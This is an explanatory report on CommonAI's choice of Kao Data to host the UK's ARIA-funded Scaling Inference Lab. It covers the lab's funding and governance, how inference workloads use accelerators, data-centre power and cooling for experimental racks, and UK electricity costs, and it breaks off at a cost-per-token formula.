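# CommonAI's choice of Kao Data to host the UK's Scaling Inference Lab

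## The October 2026 agreement and the terms needed to follow it

The Scaling Inference Lab is a publicly funded British testbed for new AI hardware. Its engineers build racks of computers around unproven technologies, run real AI models on them and compare the results with those of systems already on sale. CommonAI, the non-profit company that runs the lab, chose Kao Data, a company that builds and operates data centres, to host it. Kao Data (2026) announced the choice on 21 October.

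Under the agreement, CommonAI will deploy at least five systems, presumably experimental racks of the kind just described (Kao Data, *CommonAI selects Kao Data to host the UK's Scaling Inference Lab*, 2026). The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds the lab, set a pace of one new experimental rack every six months in *Scaling Compute* (2026), its account of the wider programme. At that pace, five racks built one after another would take two years from the first to the last. This is only an estimate based on ARIA's plan, since CommonAI could also install several at once or move in existing systems.

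Knowing that Kao Data is the host is not enough to identify the building. The company has a campus in Harlow, north of London, and in June it also described future data centres in Park Royal, in west London, and in Greater Manchester (Kao Data, 2026).

When CommonAI (2026) launched the lab in February, it promised a laboratory "embedded within real data-centre environments" but did not name any. Some of the work seems to have begun before the lab's location was announced. On 10 September, ARIA wrote in the present tense of a first system "testing" whether older and cheaper chips could still run AI models usefully, but did not say where it was.

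### The organisations and the dates

Sir Andy Hopper, Rob Mullins, Gavin Ferris and Mike Halsall, who work together as Cambridge AI Venture Partners, set up CommonAI with the investment firm Anthemis. Its core is a community interest company, a British legal form for businesses that exist to benefit a community. Start-ups, larger firms and academics join as members to solve engineering problems together. A separate company, CommonAI Compute Ltd, gives those members affordable access to AI chips, according to *CommonAI* (2026), an article by Mishcon de Reya, the law firm that helped to design the structure.

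ARIA is a public agency that funds research and development in the UK. The lab is one of two parts of its Scaling Compute programme, which began in 2024 and aims to cut the cost of AI hardware more than a thousandfold. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* describes the other part, in which research teams develop new computing components, better networks and software that simulates future machines. The thousandfold reduction is a goal for the whole programme, and no single rack has to achieve it.

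Kao Data raised its first £33 million in February 2017 and opened its first building in Harlow about a year later. According to Kao Data (2021), the campus is on the site of the laboratories where Sir Charles Kao did his Nobel Prize-winning work on optical fibre. The company now specialises in housing AI equipment, which draws far more power per cabinet than ordinary office computing and so gives off far more heat.

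The main dates so far are these:

- **16 September 2025:** Anthemis (2025) and Cambridge AI Venture Partners announce CommonAI.
- **26 February 2026:** ARIA joins CommonAI as a member and the two launch the lab, with a first £16 million of a £50 million commitment.
- **9 June 2026:** Barclays Bank UK invests in CommonAI. Tech.eu (2026) lists the amount as undisclosed.
- **June 2026:** In its AI Hardware Plan, the government promises at least £20 million more to expand the lab.
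- **10 September 2026:** ARIA describes the first three experimental systems and advertises for a director of the lab.
- **21 October 2026:** Kao Data announces the hosting agreement. Its own website carries the news under the previous day's date.
- **December 2026:** Three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, win government hardware contracts worth £146.8 million, according to Business Quarter's *Britain awards £146.8m in AI hardware contracts* (2026). Lumai is also a partner in the lab.

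ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab* lists four systems, which the agency calls clusters. The first spreads a model over older and cheaper chips, the second combines different kinds of chip, the third connects chips through optical switches, and the fourth computes with light. If "at least five" in the hosting agreement refers to clusters, ARIA has yet to name at least one of them.

### Training, inference and tokens

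A language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. A large model has tens or hundreds of billions of them, sometimes more. During training, a developer's computers process a huge amount of text and gradually adjust the weights until the model predicts the text well. During inference, which comes after training, the weights stay fixed and a computer uses them to produce an answer from a user's input.

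IT Brief UK's *CommonAI wins GBP £16m grant for new AI inference lab* (2026) explains that training needs a great deal of computing before the model has earned anything, whereas the cost of inference grows with use and continues for as long as people use the service. CommonAI says inference accounts for most of AI's computing cost and energy use. It has an obvious interest in that claim, and the split will differ between developers. The claim is plausible for a popular service, since the developer trains a given model once and then pays for every question users ask.

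Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are short, common strings of characters. A frequent word such as "house" is usually one token, while a rare word may take three or four. In English prose, a token averages about three quarters of a word. A model's input and output are both tokens, so the industry measures speed and sets prices by the token. The cloud company Nebius, which is installing equipment at Kao Data's Harlow campus, calls its inference service Token Factory.

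The arithmetic of inference is almost entirely multiplication and addition, repeated billions of times over large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor can do this, but slowly. An accelerator is a chip that performs thousands of these operations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for drawing images on screens. Depending on the job, an accelerator's speed may be limited by how many operations it can perform per second or by how fast it can fetch numbers from its memory.

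### One chatbot request, step by step

Suppose a user pastes a letter of about 750 words into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The letter and the question total about 1,000 tokens. The model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, so it takes up 70 gigabytes. It runs on a single accelerator that can perform 1,000 trillion operations a second and read 3.5 trillion bytes a second from its memory. These figures are rounded to simplify the arithmetic, but the accelerator's are close to those of a high-end GPU of the early 2020s.

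In the first phase, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. Each token needs roughly two operations for each weight, one multiplication and one addition. For the prompt that makes

2 × 70 billion × 1,000 = 140 trillion operations,

which take the accelerator 0.14 seconds. It also has to fetch the weights from memory, and 70 gigabytes at 3.5 trillion bytes a second take 0.02 seconds. It needs to do this only once, because it can apply each weight to all 1,000 tokens while it has that weight to hand. The arithmetic therefore takes seven times as long as the reading, and computing speed sets the pace.

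Prefill produces the first token of the answer. It also saves intermediate results for every token in the prompt in a store called the key-value cache, so the model does not have to process the letter again each time it adds a word to the summary.

In the second phase, decode, the model runs the token it has just produced through all the weights, together with the stored results, to get the next token. It then repeats the process with that one. Each token depends on those before it, so the model has to produce them one at a time. The arithmetic for one token is 140 billion operations, which take about 0.14 milliseconds. But the accelerator has to read all 70 gigabytes of weights again for every token, and that still takes 20 milliseconds. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99 per cent of the time, while the weights are read from memory. A summary of 300 tokens needs 299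 such steps after the first token, which take about six seconds.

An accelerator that computes twice as fast would cut the six-second wait by 0.07 seconds, which the user would not notice. One that reads memory twice as fast would save about three seconds. But if the user pasted in a whole book and asked for a one-word verdict, nearly all the time would go into prefill, and the accelerator that computes faster would save more time.

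Commercial services avoid this waste by grouping requests from many users into a batch, so that the chip reads each weight once and applies it to one token from each user. In the example, the chip could serve about 140 users this way before the arithmetic took as long as the reading, and the cost of each token would fall almost in proportion. The limit is usually lower in practice because each user has a separate key-value cache, which takes up memory, grows with the length of the conversation and must also be read at every step. Larger batches can also make each user wait longer. A chip's speed on paper is therefore a poor guide to its performance unless the model, the length of the prompts and answers, the number of users and the acceptable delay are also specified.

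### From the chip to the rack and the data centre

The example also assumed that the model fits on one accelerator, but many models do not. Operators then divide the weights among several chips, which have to exchange intermediate results for every token. The connections between the chips become a third possible cause of delay, in addition to computing and memory.

This is one reason manufacturers now sell AI hardware by the rack, a cabinet of servers with its own power, cooling and network connections. In *Building A Production-Ready Optically Connected Rack For AI Scale-Up*, Aggarwal and Chang cite systems from NVIDIA and AMD in which 72 GPUs work together, and expect engineers to link racks into groups of more than 1,000 accelerators before long. The industry usually calls any such linked group a cluster. The Scaling Inference Lab uses the word more narrowly, for one experimental system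 that CommonAI builds around a single unproven technology with at least one outside partner. ARIA uses "rack" and "cluster" almost interchangeably for these systems.

The sums above explain why the lab works at this scale. A new chip needs memory, a network, software, electricity and cooling. According to ARIA, an improvement to one component may disappear once engineers assess the whole rack, or may turn out to be worth much more than it seemed. The accelerator that computes twice as fast, for example, saves only 0.07 seconds. A faster connection between chips, on the other hand, may look like a modest gain in isolation but allow accelerators to do useful work instead of waiting for one another.

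Each of the lab's racks is what ARIA calls a "structured pilot". CommonAI inserts one unproven technology, such as an accelerator, a type of memory or a connection between chips, and gets the complete system working so that outside users can run AI models on it. Limiting each rack to one new technology should make failures easier to trace. It also spares a start-up with a promising chip from having to design the rest of the system before anyone can try the chip. That requirement is a serious obstacle in a market where the largest suppliers sell closed, complete systems.

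A finished rack has to stand somewhere, and this is where Kao Data comes in. Its trade is colocation, in which a data-centre operator rents out space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own equipment. The cloud company Ori, for instance, put a group of NVIDIA's H200 GPUs into the Harlow campus, as Kao Data (2025) announced in March of that year. Kao Data looks after the building and its supplies, Ori owns and runs the machines, and Ori's customers use those machines over the internet to train and run their models. Such contracts can be large and long. The one that Kao Data signed with Nebius in June 2026 covers 22 megawatts for ten years. (Operators measure their buildings, and much of what they sell, by electrical power, because power and the heat that results from it limit how much equipment a hall can hold.)

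If the agreement with CommonAI follows the same pattern, CommonAI will own or control the experimental racks and Kao Data will keep them powered, cooled and connected. Ori's GPUs came from a manufacturer that sells them in quantity, and their power and cooling requirements were known. But each of CommonAI's racks will contain at least one important part that has not yet been proven in a working system, and its requirements may change while engineers are still getting it to run.

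## Who pays for the lab, who runs it and how partners are chosen

Public bodies have so far promised the lab £75 million. ARIA is providing £50 million, which includes the £16 million grant of February 2026, and central government is providing the other £25 million. In June the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) set aside at least £20 million for the lab to take on more companies and build larger systems. Ministers raised that sum to £25 million on 8 December, according to the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026).

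ARIA puts the budget of its whole Scaling Compute programme, which began with 12 research projects, at nearly £100 million. The lab's £50 million presumably comes out of that budget, which would leave a little under £50 million for the research projects and everything else. The government's money seems to be separate, because ARIA gave the same programme total before and after the government joined. Adding the £100 million to the £75 million would therefore probably count £50 million twice.

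The £75 million works out at £15 million for each of the five systems in the hosting agreement. That has to cover engineers' salaries, testing and presumably the rent at Kao Data, so the equipment in an average rack should cost the public much less than £15 million. CommonAI may also build more than five systems, which would lower the average. The £75 million excludes contributions from the companies whose technology goes into the racks.

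### CommonAI's companies and members

CommonAI, the body that spends this money, was incorporated on 23 December 2024 as a private company limited by guarantee without share capital, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for COMMONAI LTD (16148520)*. It was a community interest company (CIC) by its public launch nine months later.

A company without share capital has no shareholders, so nobody can draw a dividend from it or sell a stake in it. A community interest company (CIC) also has an asset lock, which means it must use its assets for the benefit of its community and can otherwise transfer them only at full market value or to another body with the same kind of lock. It must publish a yearly report on its work for that community, and a public regulator can intervene if it strays from its purpose. A CIC can still trade, make a surplus and sell services to profit-making firms,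 and its directors can hold posts in other companies.

CommonAI Compute Ltd, which sells access to AI chips, has no asset lock. CorpSignals' *Commonai Compute Ltd* lists it as an ordinary private company, founded on the same day as the CIC and registered at the same Cambridge address. Barclays backs it financially, and it is a member of the lab's programme. According to a June job advertisement, CommonAI's *Senior Product Developer, AI Infrastructure Applications* (2026), the CIC's programmes "feed into our commercial product development". An August advertisement, CommonAI's *Software Engineer* (2026), repeated the point and offered stock options.

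A third company, CommonAI Holdings, is privately owned. Endole's *Commonai Holdings Limited* lists six shareholders and four directors. The directors include Gavin Ferris and Sir Andy Hopper, who also lead the non-profit CIC as chief executive and chairman, and Amy Nauiokas, the founder of Anthemis.

Organisations join the CIC through whichever programme suits them, and CommonAI manages the work. The Scaling Inference Lab was the first programme. The second, High Assurance, is for users of AI in regulated fields such as finance, where mistakes are expensive.

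ARIA supports this model by citing the record of lowRISC, another Cambridge CIC. Its best-known project is OpenTitan, an open-source design for a small security chip that checks at startup that nobody has tampered with a computer's software. Google and other companies now use the chip. Mishcon de Reya, which worked on both OpenTitan and CommonAI, says it is the first commercial chip developed as open source and is shipping in Chromebook laptops. The government evidently likes the model too, since in December it gave lowRISC a new Secure Hardware Lab to run.

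OpenTitan is good evidence that a non-profit can get companies to share engineering work and carry the result into mass production, but weaker evidence that CommonAI can run a testbed. OpenTitan's backers all wanted one chip to succeed, and they had several years after the project's announcement in 2019 to get it into a laptop. CommonAI has to work with a different technology every few months and report any disappointing results.

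### From a form to a working rack

A company with an idea for a cluster applies through a form on ARIA's website, and CommonAI CIC runs the selection. ARIA's invitation gives no deadline or scoring criteria. It is also hard to infer what CommonAI looks for from the first partners, because ARIA introduced them on the same page that invited others to apply, so they presumably came in by another route.

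The partner has to match the public money by contributing to the development of its own technology. It can contribute cash, technical work or both, so a start-up short of cash could perhaps offer prototypes and its engineers' time. ARIA pays for fitting the technology into a complete rack and testing it. The invitation does not specify how CommonAI will value an unsold prototype or a month of an engineer's work. If CommonAI overvalued these contributions, the public would pay for more than half of the project.

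Much of the integration is software work. In June CommonAI advertised for an engineer (*Senior Software Engineer (vLLM)*, 2026) to add support for the lab's unfamiliar hardware to vLLM, a widely used open-source program that runs a model and serves its answers to many users at once. Without such support, even a very fast chip can be useless to a customer who does not want to rewrite software for it. The engineer will also measure delay, throughput and how fully the hardware is used, and offer improvements to the public vLLM project.

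CommonAI expects outside users of a finished rack to include researchers, start-ups and larger companies in fields such as finance and healthcare. The Cabinet Office reported in December that the lab was already running real workloads on British hardware, but it did not name the users or the hardware. ARIA and CommonAI do not explain in their descriptions of the lab how outsiders apply for time on a rack or whether they have to pay for it.

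The cycle then starts again. Six months per rack is quick for an industry in which a new chip commonly takes two years or more to design and manufacture, so the schedule favours partners whose hardware already works on a bench. ARIA may have relaxed the schedule since, because it promised this pace in an earlier version of its page on the lab but not in the current one. It did, however, repeat the target in its September article. ARIA had named four clusters less than ten months after the launch, which is ahead of schedule if naming a partner counts, though finished racks are a better measure.

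### Who owns and who sees the results

Partners share infrastructure but keep their intellectual property and control of their data, according to Intralink, a consultancy that is looking for CommonAI members in Japan. Technology that members develop together goes into a shared collection called the Digital Commons. Members may use it in their own products and license it commercially, and after a set period CommonAI releases some of it as open source. Improvements to vLLM can reach the public sooner, once the project's maintainers accept them.

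It is less clear how these rules apply to measurements. If a rack turned out to be slower and more expensive to run than the commercial system beside it, its maker would have good reason to keep that quiet, while a possible buyer or another start-up with a similar idea would want to know. Ferris promised "open benchmarks" when the lab opened, but the public descriptions of the lab include no commitment to publish every result, no timetable, and no rule on whether a partner may withhold a report it dislikes. ARIA's grant agreement with CommonAI may well cover these points. If so, publishing the relevant clauses would help anyone deciding how far to rely on the lab's figures.

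### Whether CommonAI can judge its own partners

CommonAI chooses a partner, spends months building a system with it and then measures how good the system is. By then it has an interest in a good result, because a poor one may reflect badly on its choice of partner or its engineering, and good results make it easier to ask for more money.

Publicity for the lab has claimed results that have not yet been measured. Before the experiment had been run, ARIA's first list of partners announced that Callosum, which combines different kinds of chip, would show that its approach "delivers dramatically better cost-performance gains". In June the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* stated that the lab was "already delivering results", and gave as its example an optical system that Oriole Networks and AMD had yet to deploy. Both statements show that the lab's funders are hoping for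 favourable results.

Some of the people and institutions around the lab also have money at stake, or may have later. Anthemis plans a series of venture funds under the CommonAI name, and the companies they invest in will get access to the CommonAI platform as well as capital. If one of these funds bought into a hardware company, a favourable report from the lab could raise the value of its investment. This is hypothetical for now, since the first fund is for businesses that apply AI in regulated industries. The government already has money at stake, since it helps to pay for the lab, has backed Callosum with public investment and has agreed to buy hardware from Lumai, another of the lab's partners. AMD works with Oriole in the lab and sells complete AI racks of the kind the lab uses for comparison.

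ARIA and CommonAI do, however, offer several safeguards. The CIC has no shareholders who could profit from a flattering result, and Ferris described it at its launch as "unconflicted", according to Anthemis. That holds for the CIC alone, but less clearly for a group in which its chief executive and chairman also sit on the board of a company with private owners. Suraj Bramhavar, who directs Scaling Compute for ARIA, called the lab a "rigorous, independent platform". ARIA also requires every rack to be compared with commercial systems, and gave a company called Sequrity.AI the job of helping to ensure that those systems are the best available. But Sequrity.AI was also to supply software that makes the first clusters run faster, so it would be helping to assess its own work.

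One argument for keeping the builders close to the tests is that an outside laboratory might set up an unfamiliar prototype badly and blame the chip. CommonAI's engineers will know which delays come from the new technology and which from unfinished software. But this knowledge can also bias the comparison. If the engineers spend four months tuning the experimental rack and a week on the commercial one, the experimental rack will look better than it is.

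How much this matters depends on what the lab reports. Outside users can confirm that a rack runs a given model and keeps running it, but a claim that it does so at a third of the cost is much harder to check, because the engineers choose the test conditions.

Open records would solve much of the problem. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, runs a public benchmark for AI hardware and publishes the instructions and full logs for every test. A manufacturer who thinks the testers mishandled its system can check what they did. CommonAI could do the same and let the makers of the commercial systems propose their own settings. Start-ups may object that the logs would expose an unfinished design to competitors, but delaying publication by some months would meet much of that objection. Without open records or an outside evaluator, a buyer should treat the lab's cost comparisons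 as coming from an interested party, even if that party is well informed and honest.

### The search for a director

A new director, whom ARIA has yet to appoint, will be partly responsible for rules of this kind. Bramhavar is nearing the end of his term, and ARIA is looking for a Scaling Inference Lab Director to take over leading the lab. CommonAI already has a programme manager for the lab, David Stringer, so the new post seems to be mainly about the lab's direction and future.

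The turnover is deliberate. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that the agency gives its programme directors a fixed period to define a programme, fund it and show progress, because a deadline creates urgency. ARIA took the idea from ARPA, the American defence research agency. A fixed term suits research projects that will end anyway, but it suits a testbed less well, because a testbed becomes more useful as its methods settle and its results accumulate.

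ARIA's job description makes the director responsible for the lab's operating model, "long-term funding approach and governance arrangements", which suggests that these are not yet settled. The lab has public money for its present round of racks, but apparently no settled source of income after that. The director could ask for further grants, raise money from CommonAI's members or charge for tests. Charging hardware makers would be the riskiest option for the lab's independence, because the lab would then depend on fees from the firms whose products it judges. Data-centre operators and other possible buyers would be safer customers, since they lose money if a report overrates the hardware, but they are unlikely to pay until the lab has published comparisons that they trust.

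## What the data centre supplies to an experimental rack

A rack turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat, so a data centre has to deliver power and remove heat at the same rate, day and night. Kao Data will have to do this for machines that may never have run as complete systems.

### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches a large data centre at thousands of volts. Transformers on the site lower the voltage to about 400, and switchgear divides the supply among separate circuits, usually with two routes to each rack in case one fails. The electricity also passes through an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries keep the current flowing after a power cut until the backup generators start. According to Kao Data, the generators at Harlow run on hydrotreated vegetable oil, a substitute for diesel.

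Inside a modern AI rack, power supplies convert the alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts and feed it into a busbar, a thick metal bar that runs up the cabinet. Each server takes its power from the bar, and small converters beside the chips lower the voltage to about one volt. Delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current, so a rack that draws 120 kilowatts (kW) at 50 volts needs 2,400 amperes. A British house usually has a main fuse of 100 amperes or less. *Nvidia backs open standards for AI factory builds* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's latest open rack design has a liquid-cooled busbar for 5,000 amperes and supports racks of up to 250 kW.

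A rack's power density is the number of kilowatts it draws. Engineers designed older data centres around racks of 5 to 10 kW, according to the cloud company CUDO Compute, whereas AI racks now routinely draw 30 to 80 kW and some products need 100 to 150 kW. A hall with plenty of spare power overall can still be unable to deliver 120 kW to a single rack, or to cool it.

### Getting the heat out

In an air-cooled hall, server fans draw in cool air at the front of the rack and blow hot air out at the back. Panels around the hot side keep the two streams apart, and the building's cooling plant chills the hot air and returns it. This works for racks of up to a few tens of kilowatts. Kao Data's *AI & HPC*, which describes the company's services, gives 40 kW as the company's limit for air cooling.

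A 120 kW rack is much harder to cool. If the air warms by 15 degrees in the cabinet, the fans have to push nearly seven cubic metres through every second. Water can carry about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so two litres a second would be enough.

Direct-to-chip cooling uses this difference. Engineers fix a metal plate with fine channels to each of the hottest chips and pump coolant through it. Supermicro's *Success Story xAI Colossus Cluster* (2024) describes the plumbing in one very large AI installation. A coolant distribution unit feeds a pipe on the side of the rack, which feeds a smaller pipe for each server. The warm coolant returns to the distribution unit and transfers its heat to a separate water loop. The building's equipment releases that heat outdoors. Keeping the loops separate protects the narrow channels from dirt in the building's pipes and limits how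 much liquid can escape from a leaking rack.

The servers still need some fans, because parts such as memory and power supplies heat the air around them. If the liquid removes 85 per cent of the heat from a 120 kW rack, the remaining 18 kW is more than a whole rack gave off in an older hall.

Poor cooling could also spoil the lab's measurements. An overheated GPU usually slows down instead of failing, as CUDO Compute points out. A rack with too little coolant might therefore complete a test without an error but score badly for reasons unrelated to the new technology.

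Some of CommonAI's racks may not need liquid cooling, although Kao Data's *Hype Cycle to Power Cycle* calls it "a baseline requirement" for any data centre. The chip company SambaNova sells inference racks that draw about 20 kW and need only air cooling, and Suraj Bramhavar has said that the programme emphasises "low-power compute". Liquid cooling is also possible in a hall without water pipes. Google Cloud describes a system called Brazos that collects up to about 60 kW of heat from a rack in liquid and releases it into the hall's hot air. The building's air cooling still has to remove all 60 kW, so this works more easily for one or two racks than for a row of them.

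### How much power the building itself uses

Pumps, chillers and fans all need electricity, and transformers and batteries lose some as heat. Operators express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the total power that a site draws divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead at all. Kao Data gives a figure of 1.2 for its halls, so a 120 kW rack needs

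120 kW × 1.2 = 144 kW

from the grid, of which 24 kW goes on overhead.

PUE is useful for comparing buildings but can mislead when comparing racks, because it counts the fans inside a server as computing equipment. Suppose that 12 of the rack's 120 kW drive its fans, and that liquid cooling cuts this to 2 kW while the building's overhead stays at 24 kW. The total falls from 144 to 134 kW, yet PUE worsens slightly, from 1.20 to 1.22. CommonAI would do better to measure all the electricity that each rack and its cooling use to do the same work. Applying the building's average PUE to every rack would also hide any saving from a design that needs less cooling.

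### Kao Data's buildings and customers

The first building at Harlow has a capacity of 8.8 megawatts (MW). The second, which opened in 2023, has 10 MW and room for up to 1,800 racks, according to Digitalisation World's *Kao Data's second, 10MW Harlow Data Centre is live*. A full building would average only 5.6 kW per rack, so installing dense AI equipment there means keeping other racks' loads much lighter or leaving floor space empty.

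Kao Data designed the third building, KLON-03, for denser equipment. Capacity Media's *Kao Data launches high-density AI data centre with liquid cooling in Harlow* reports that the building has 17.6 MW of capacity, a mixture of air and liquid cooling, and racks of up to 130 kW. At 130 kW each, about 135 racks would use all the building's power.

The company has since changed the design. Its chief executive, Spencer Lamb, told Data Centre Magazine (2026) that KLON-03 now supplies liquid to the chips from a chiller-based system (chillers are large refrigeration machines) and has double the capacity of the earlier buildings. Since 17.6 MW is twice 8.8 MW, he was probably describing the capacity already announced, not a further increase. The limit per rack may matter more to the lab. NVIDIA's 250 kW design would need almost twice the 130 kW per rack in the original plan. Unless the redesign raised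 that limit, CommonAI might have trouble installing the densest commercial systems for comparison.

Nebius has a ten-year contract for 22 MW, which is 60 per cent of the combined 36.4 MW of the campus's three buildings. It will fill the space with NVIDIA GPUs as part of a £1.7 billion investment in the UK, and was already installing them in August. The equipment will not all fit in KLON-03, and Kao Data's *A long time ago in a place called Harlow…* (2026) confirms that it will occupy two buildings.

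Kao Data also has a data centre in Slough, west of London, which it opened before starting on the second Harlow building. The trade magazine Intelligent Data Centres reported that Infratil, a New Zealand infrastructure investor, invested in the company around the same time. Including the planned sites at Park Royal and in Greater Manchester, Kao Data puts its portfolio at more than 237 MW, some of it in buildings it has yet to construct.

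Kao Data hosted Cambridge-1, an NVIDIA machine that AIwire's *Kao Data and Scan Business Form Strategic Partnership* (2021) described as the UK's most powerful supercomputer. The company says it got the machine running in 20 weeks during the pandemic. It also says that InstaDeep, an AI company, built its own cluster there in 28 kW racks. These projects are good evidence that the staff can install dense, custom-built systems, though both used processors and network equipment that were already on sale.

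### Where the lab's power could come from

In June, four months before the hosting announcement, Kao Data wrote that Harlow's "original 43MVA is now fully contracted". An MVA, or megavolt-ampere, is roughly a megawatt for this kind of equipment. The figure is consistent with the buildings' 36.4 MW of computing, which would draw nearly 44 MW at a PUE of 1.2. So if the lab is at Harlow, it is unclear which part of the supply it will use.

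The lab will not need much power. Five racks of 120 kW would draw 600 kW before overhead, less than 2 per cent of the computing capacity at Harlow. Kao Data's smaller technology suites (separate halls) each supply 1,100 kW, so all five racks would fit in one. If CommonAI ran a commercial rack of the same power beside each of them, the total would be 1,200 kW, slightly more than one of these suites supplies. But the lab may never need to run everything at once, and its lower-power racks would leave spare capacity.

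A campus with no power left to sell can still have room for a tenant of this size. CommonAI's share may already have been among the contracts when Kao Data made its statement, or another customer may have given up some of its allocation. Tenants commonly reserve more power than they use, but an operator cannot safely promise the unused power to someone else without the tenant's agreement. The smallest prototypes could use single racks of 1 to 20 kW, which Kao Data's partner ServerChoice rents out, normally in the first Harlow building. Slough is another possibility. Kao Data also plans more capacity at Harlow, but it expects to develop this "during the coming years", probably too late for the first racks.

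Connecting a new building to the grid would take too long. The law firm BCLP, citing the energy regulator Ofgem, reports in *The energy nexus UK data centres and power strategy* that the queue for new electricity connections has grown from 41 to 125 gigawatts since November 2024. Some developers have received connection dates of 2037 or later. Many projects in such a queue may never go ahead, but a lab that wants a new rack every six months hardly has time to find out which. An existing connection is therefore one of the most useful things Kao Data can offer.

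### Hosting equipment that may not work

A prototype may not fit the hall. Servers come in two common widths, the traditional 19 inches and the 21 inches favoured by the Open Compute Project, a group that publishes open hardware designs. NVIDIA's latest design, which it has contributed to the project, accepts 19-inch equipment directly. Kao Data's halls meet the project's requirements for buildings. A start-up that follows such standards will save CommonAI a good deal of work. Coolant can be a harder problem than width, because a new chip may need a different temperature or flow rate from its neighbours, and some metals corrode when they share a liquid.

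Demand for power will also be erratic. A rack may sit almost idle for a week while engineers repair its software, then jump to full power when a test begins. Kao Data has to keep the full 120 kW available throughout, and its cooling has to respond before the chips overheat. Low use can also raise the PUE. If the 24 kW of overhead in the earlier example stayed constant while the rack drew only 30 kW, the PUE would be 1.8. The company says that its first building keeps to 1.2 even at partial load, but that figure is for the whole building, not for one half-idle rack with its own pumps.

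Engineers need to reach a prototype often, sometimes at short notice, to replace a board or tighten a hose. An ordinary tenant may leave a working server alone for months, and data centres design their security rules for that kind of customer. Kao Data rents private cages with biometric locks, which would let CommonAI's staff and partners work on their own racks without going near anyone else's. But the company generally offers these cages for groups of about 34 racks or more, so the lab would need a smaller version.

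Kao Data guarantees its customers 100 per cent uptime, which presumably covers the building's power and cooling but not the customers' own machines. A short circuit or coolant leak in an experimental rack must therefore not interrupt the supply to a bank or a hospital researcher in the same hall. The usual precautions are separate circuit breakers, leak detectors, valves that shut off a single rack and, ideally, a coolant distribution unit that serves only the lab. Kao Data describes its halls as "concurrently maintainable", meaning that staff can service any part of the power and cooling systems without switching off tenants' equipment. That helps with planned work on the lab's supply but would not contain a leak.

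Outside users will reach the racks over a network, and Harlow is well placed to provide that connection. Jisc, which runs the Janet network for British universities, chose to refer its members to the campus because the two already had a high-capacity link, according to CDO Magazine's *Kao Data Partners with Jisc to Accelerate UK Public Sector* (2023). Sending text questions and answers takes very little capacity, but uploading a model's weights takes much more. The 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example would take about an hour and a half to upload at 100 megabits a second, but less than a minute at 10 gigabits a second.

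### A commercial hall or a research laboratory

The British government has taken a different approach to hosting another project with unproven chips. It plans to spend £750 million on a supercomputer that combines established hardware with new inference chips, some bought through its Advance Market Commitment, a promise to buy chips that meet its terms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Expression of Interest* (2026), which invited potential hosts, allows only research organisations to lead a bid, so a company such as Kao Data could take part only as a partner.

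A good commercial operator could meet many of DSIT's requirements, including up to 10 MW of power by early 2028, high-density cooling, a fast link to Janet and recognised security certificates. But DSIT also wants a host that can help scientists use the machine, train specialists and solve problems with the suppliers of new hardware. It prefers that public investment in power and buildings leave assets the country can keep using, which rent paid to a private landlord would not do.

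These reasons apply less to the Scaling Inference Lab. CommonAI brings its own engineers, so it does not need a landlord who can debug a new chip, and its few racks do not justify a new building. The supercomputer will need as much as 20 to 30 MW by 2030, perhaps 40 times the power of five dense racks.

American national laboratories show what a research setting does well. Argonne's AI Testbed gives scientists time on machines from companies such as Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. ALCF, the Argonne computing centre that runs it, wants to learn how well these machines handle scientific programs and how to combine them with its supercomputers. DOE, the US Department of Energy, says its laboratories run such varied programs that no single design suits them all. It therefore makes sense for the laboratories to test many machines on their own work. Such tests are less useful to a company that wants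 to know whether a rack can serve thousands of chatbot users at a profit.

A commercial hall has advantages for answering that question. The rack has to work with the power, cooling and safety rules that a customer would impose, and an awkward requirement, such as unusually cold water, shows up early as an extra cost. In a university machine room, a technician might find a way around the requirement, and the electricity bill may go to another department. But a university can often tolerate an interruption that would put a commercial operator in breach of contract. Early prototypes that are likely to leak or trip the power probably belong on a laboratory bench first.

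Placing a rack in a commercial data centre does not by itself make a test realistic. If three of the rack's designers have to be on site every day, the test has not shown that it can run commercially, even if the rack next to it does. To account for this, CommonAI could record how often people had to intervene, along with the power and coolant the rack received. These records would also help show whether the building or the prototype was at fault when something stopped.

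### The price of British electricity

Kao Data has campaigned over the cost of power. Kao Data's *Can the UK Produce a Frontier AI Company?* (2025), a guest article by Jennifer Umoke, the founder of a British AI start-up, cites the company's research on the price of running one gigawatt for a year. It puts the cost at about £1.8 billion in the UK and £438 million in the United States. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so the implied prices are

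- UK: £1.8 billion ÷ 8.76 billion = 20.5p per kilowatt-hour
- US: £438 million ÷ 8.76 billion = 5p per kilowatt-hour

The British price is therefore about four times the American one. Kao Data has an interest in cheaper electricity, because it would make the company's UK data-centre capacity easier to sell. The article also objects that data centres do not qualify for the government's relief for energy-intensive industries.

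The estimate is not an official statistic, and the ratio depends heavily on which customers it compares. Large users often pay less per unit than small ones, American prices vary widely between states, and a quoted price may or may not include taxes and network charges. A fair check would compare official prices for very large users in both countries, with the same charges included. Until someone does this, it is safer to treat the fourfold gap as an industry claim than as the difference the lab or its customers would face.

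Electricity is a modest expense for the lab. By Kao Data's figures, power for a 120 kW rack that drew 144 kW from the grid all year would cost about £259,000 in the UK and £63,000 in the United States. If CommonAI divided the lab's public money equally among five systems, the UK cost would be under 2 per cent of each system's share.

The difference could matter much more to a buyer with hundreds of racks. A new design that did the same work with half the electricity would save about £130,000 a year per rack at the British price, but only £32,000 at the American one. If it cost £200,000 more to buy than the commercial alternative, it would pay for itself in about a year and a half in Harlow and in more than six years in the United States. The owner might well have replaced it by then.

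## How the cost of a new rack is compared with a commercial one

Electricity is only part of the cost of running a rack, because the owner also has to recover the price of the equipment. To compare two racks, a buyer can add these costs and divide by what each rack produces:

cost per token = (hourly equipment cost + power × power usage effectiveness × electricity price) ÷ tokens per hour

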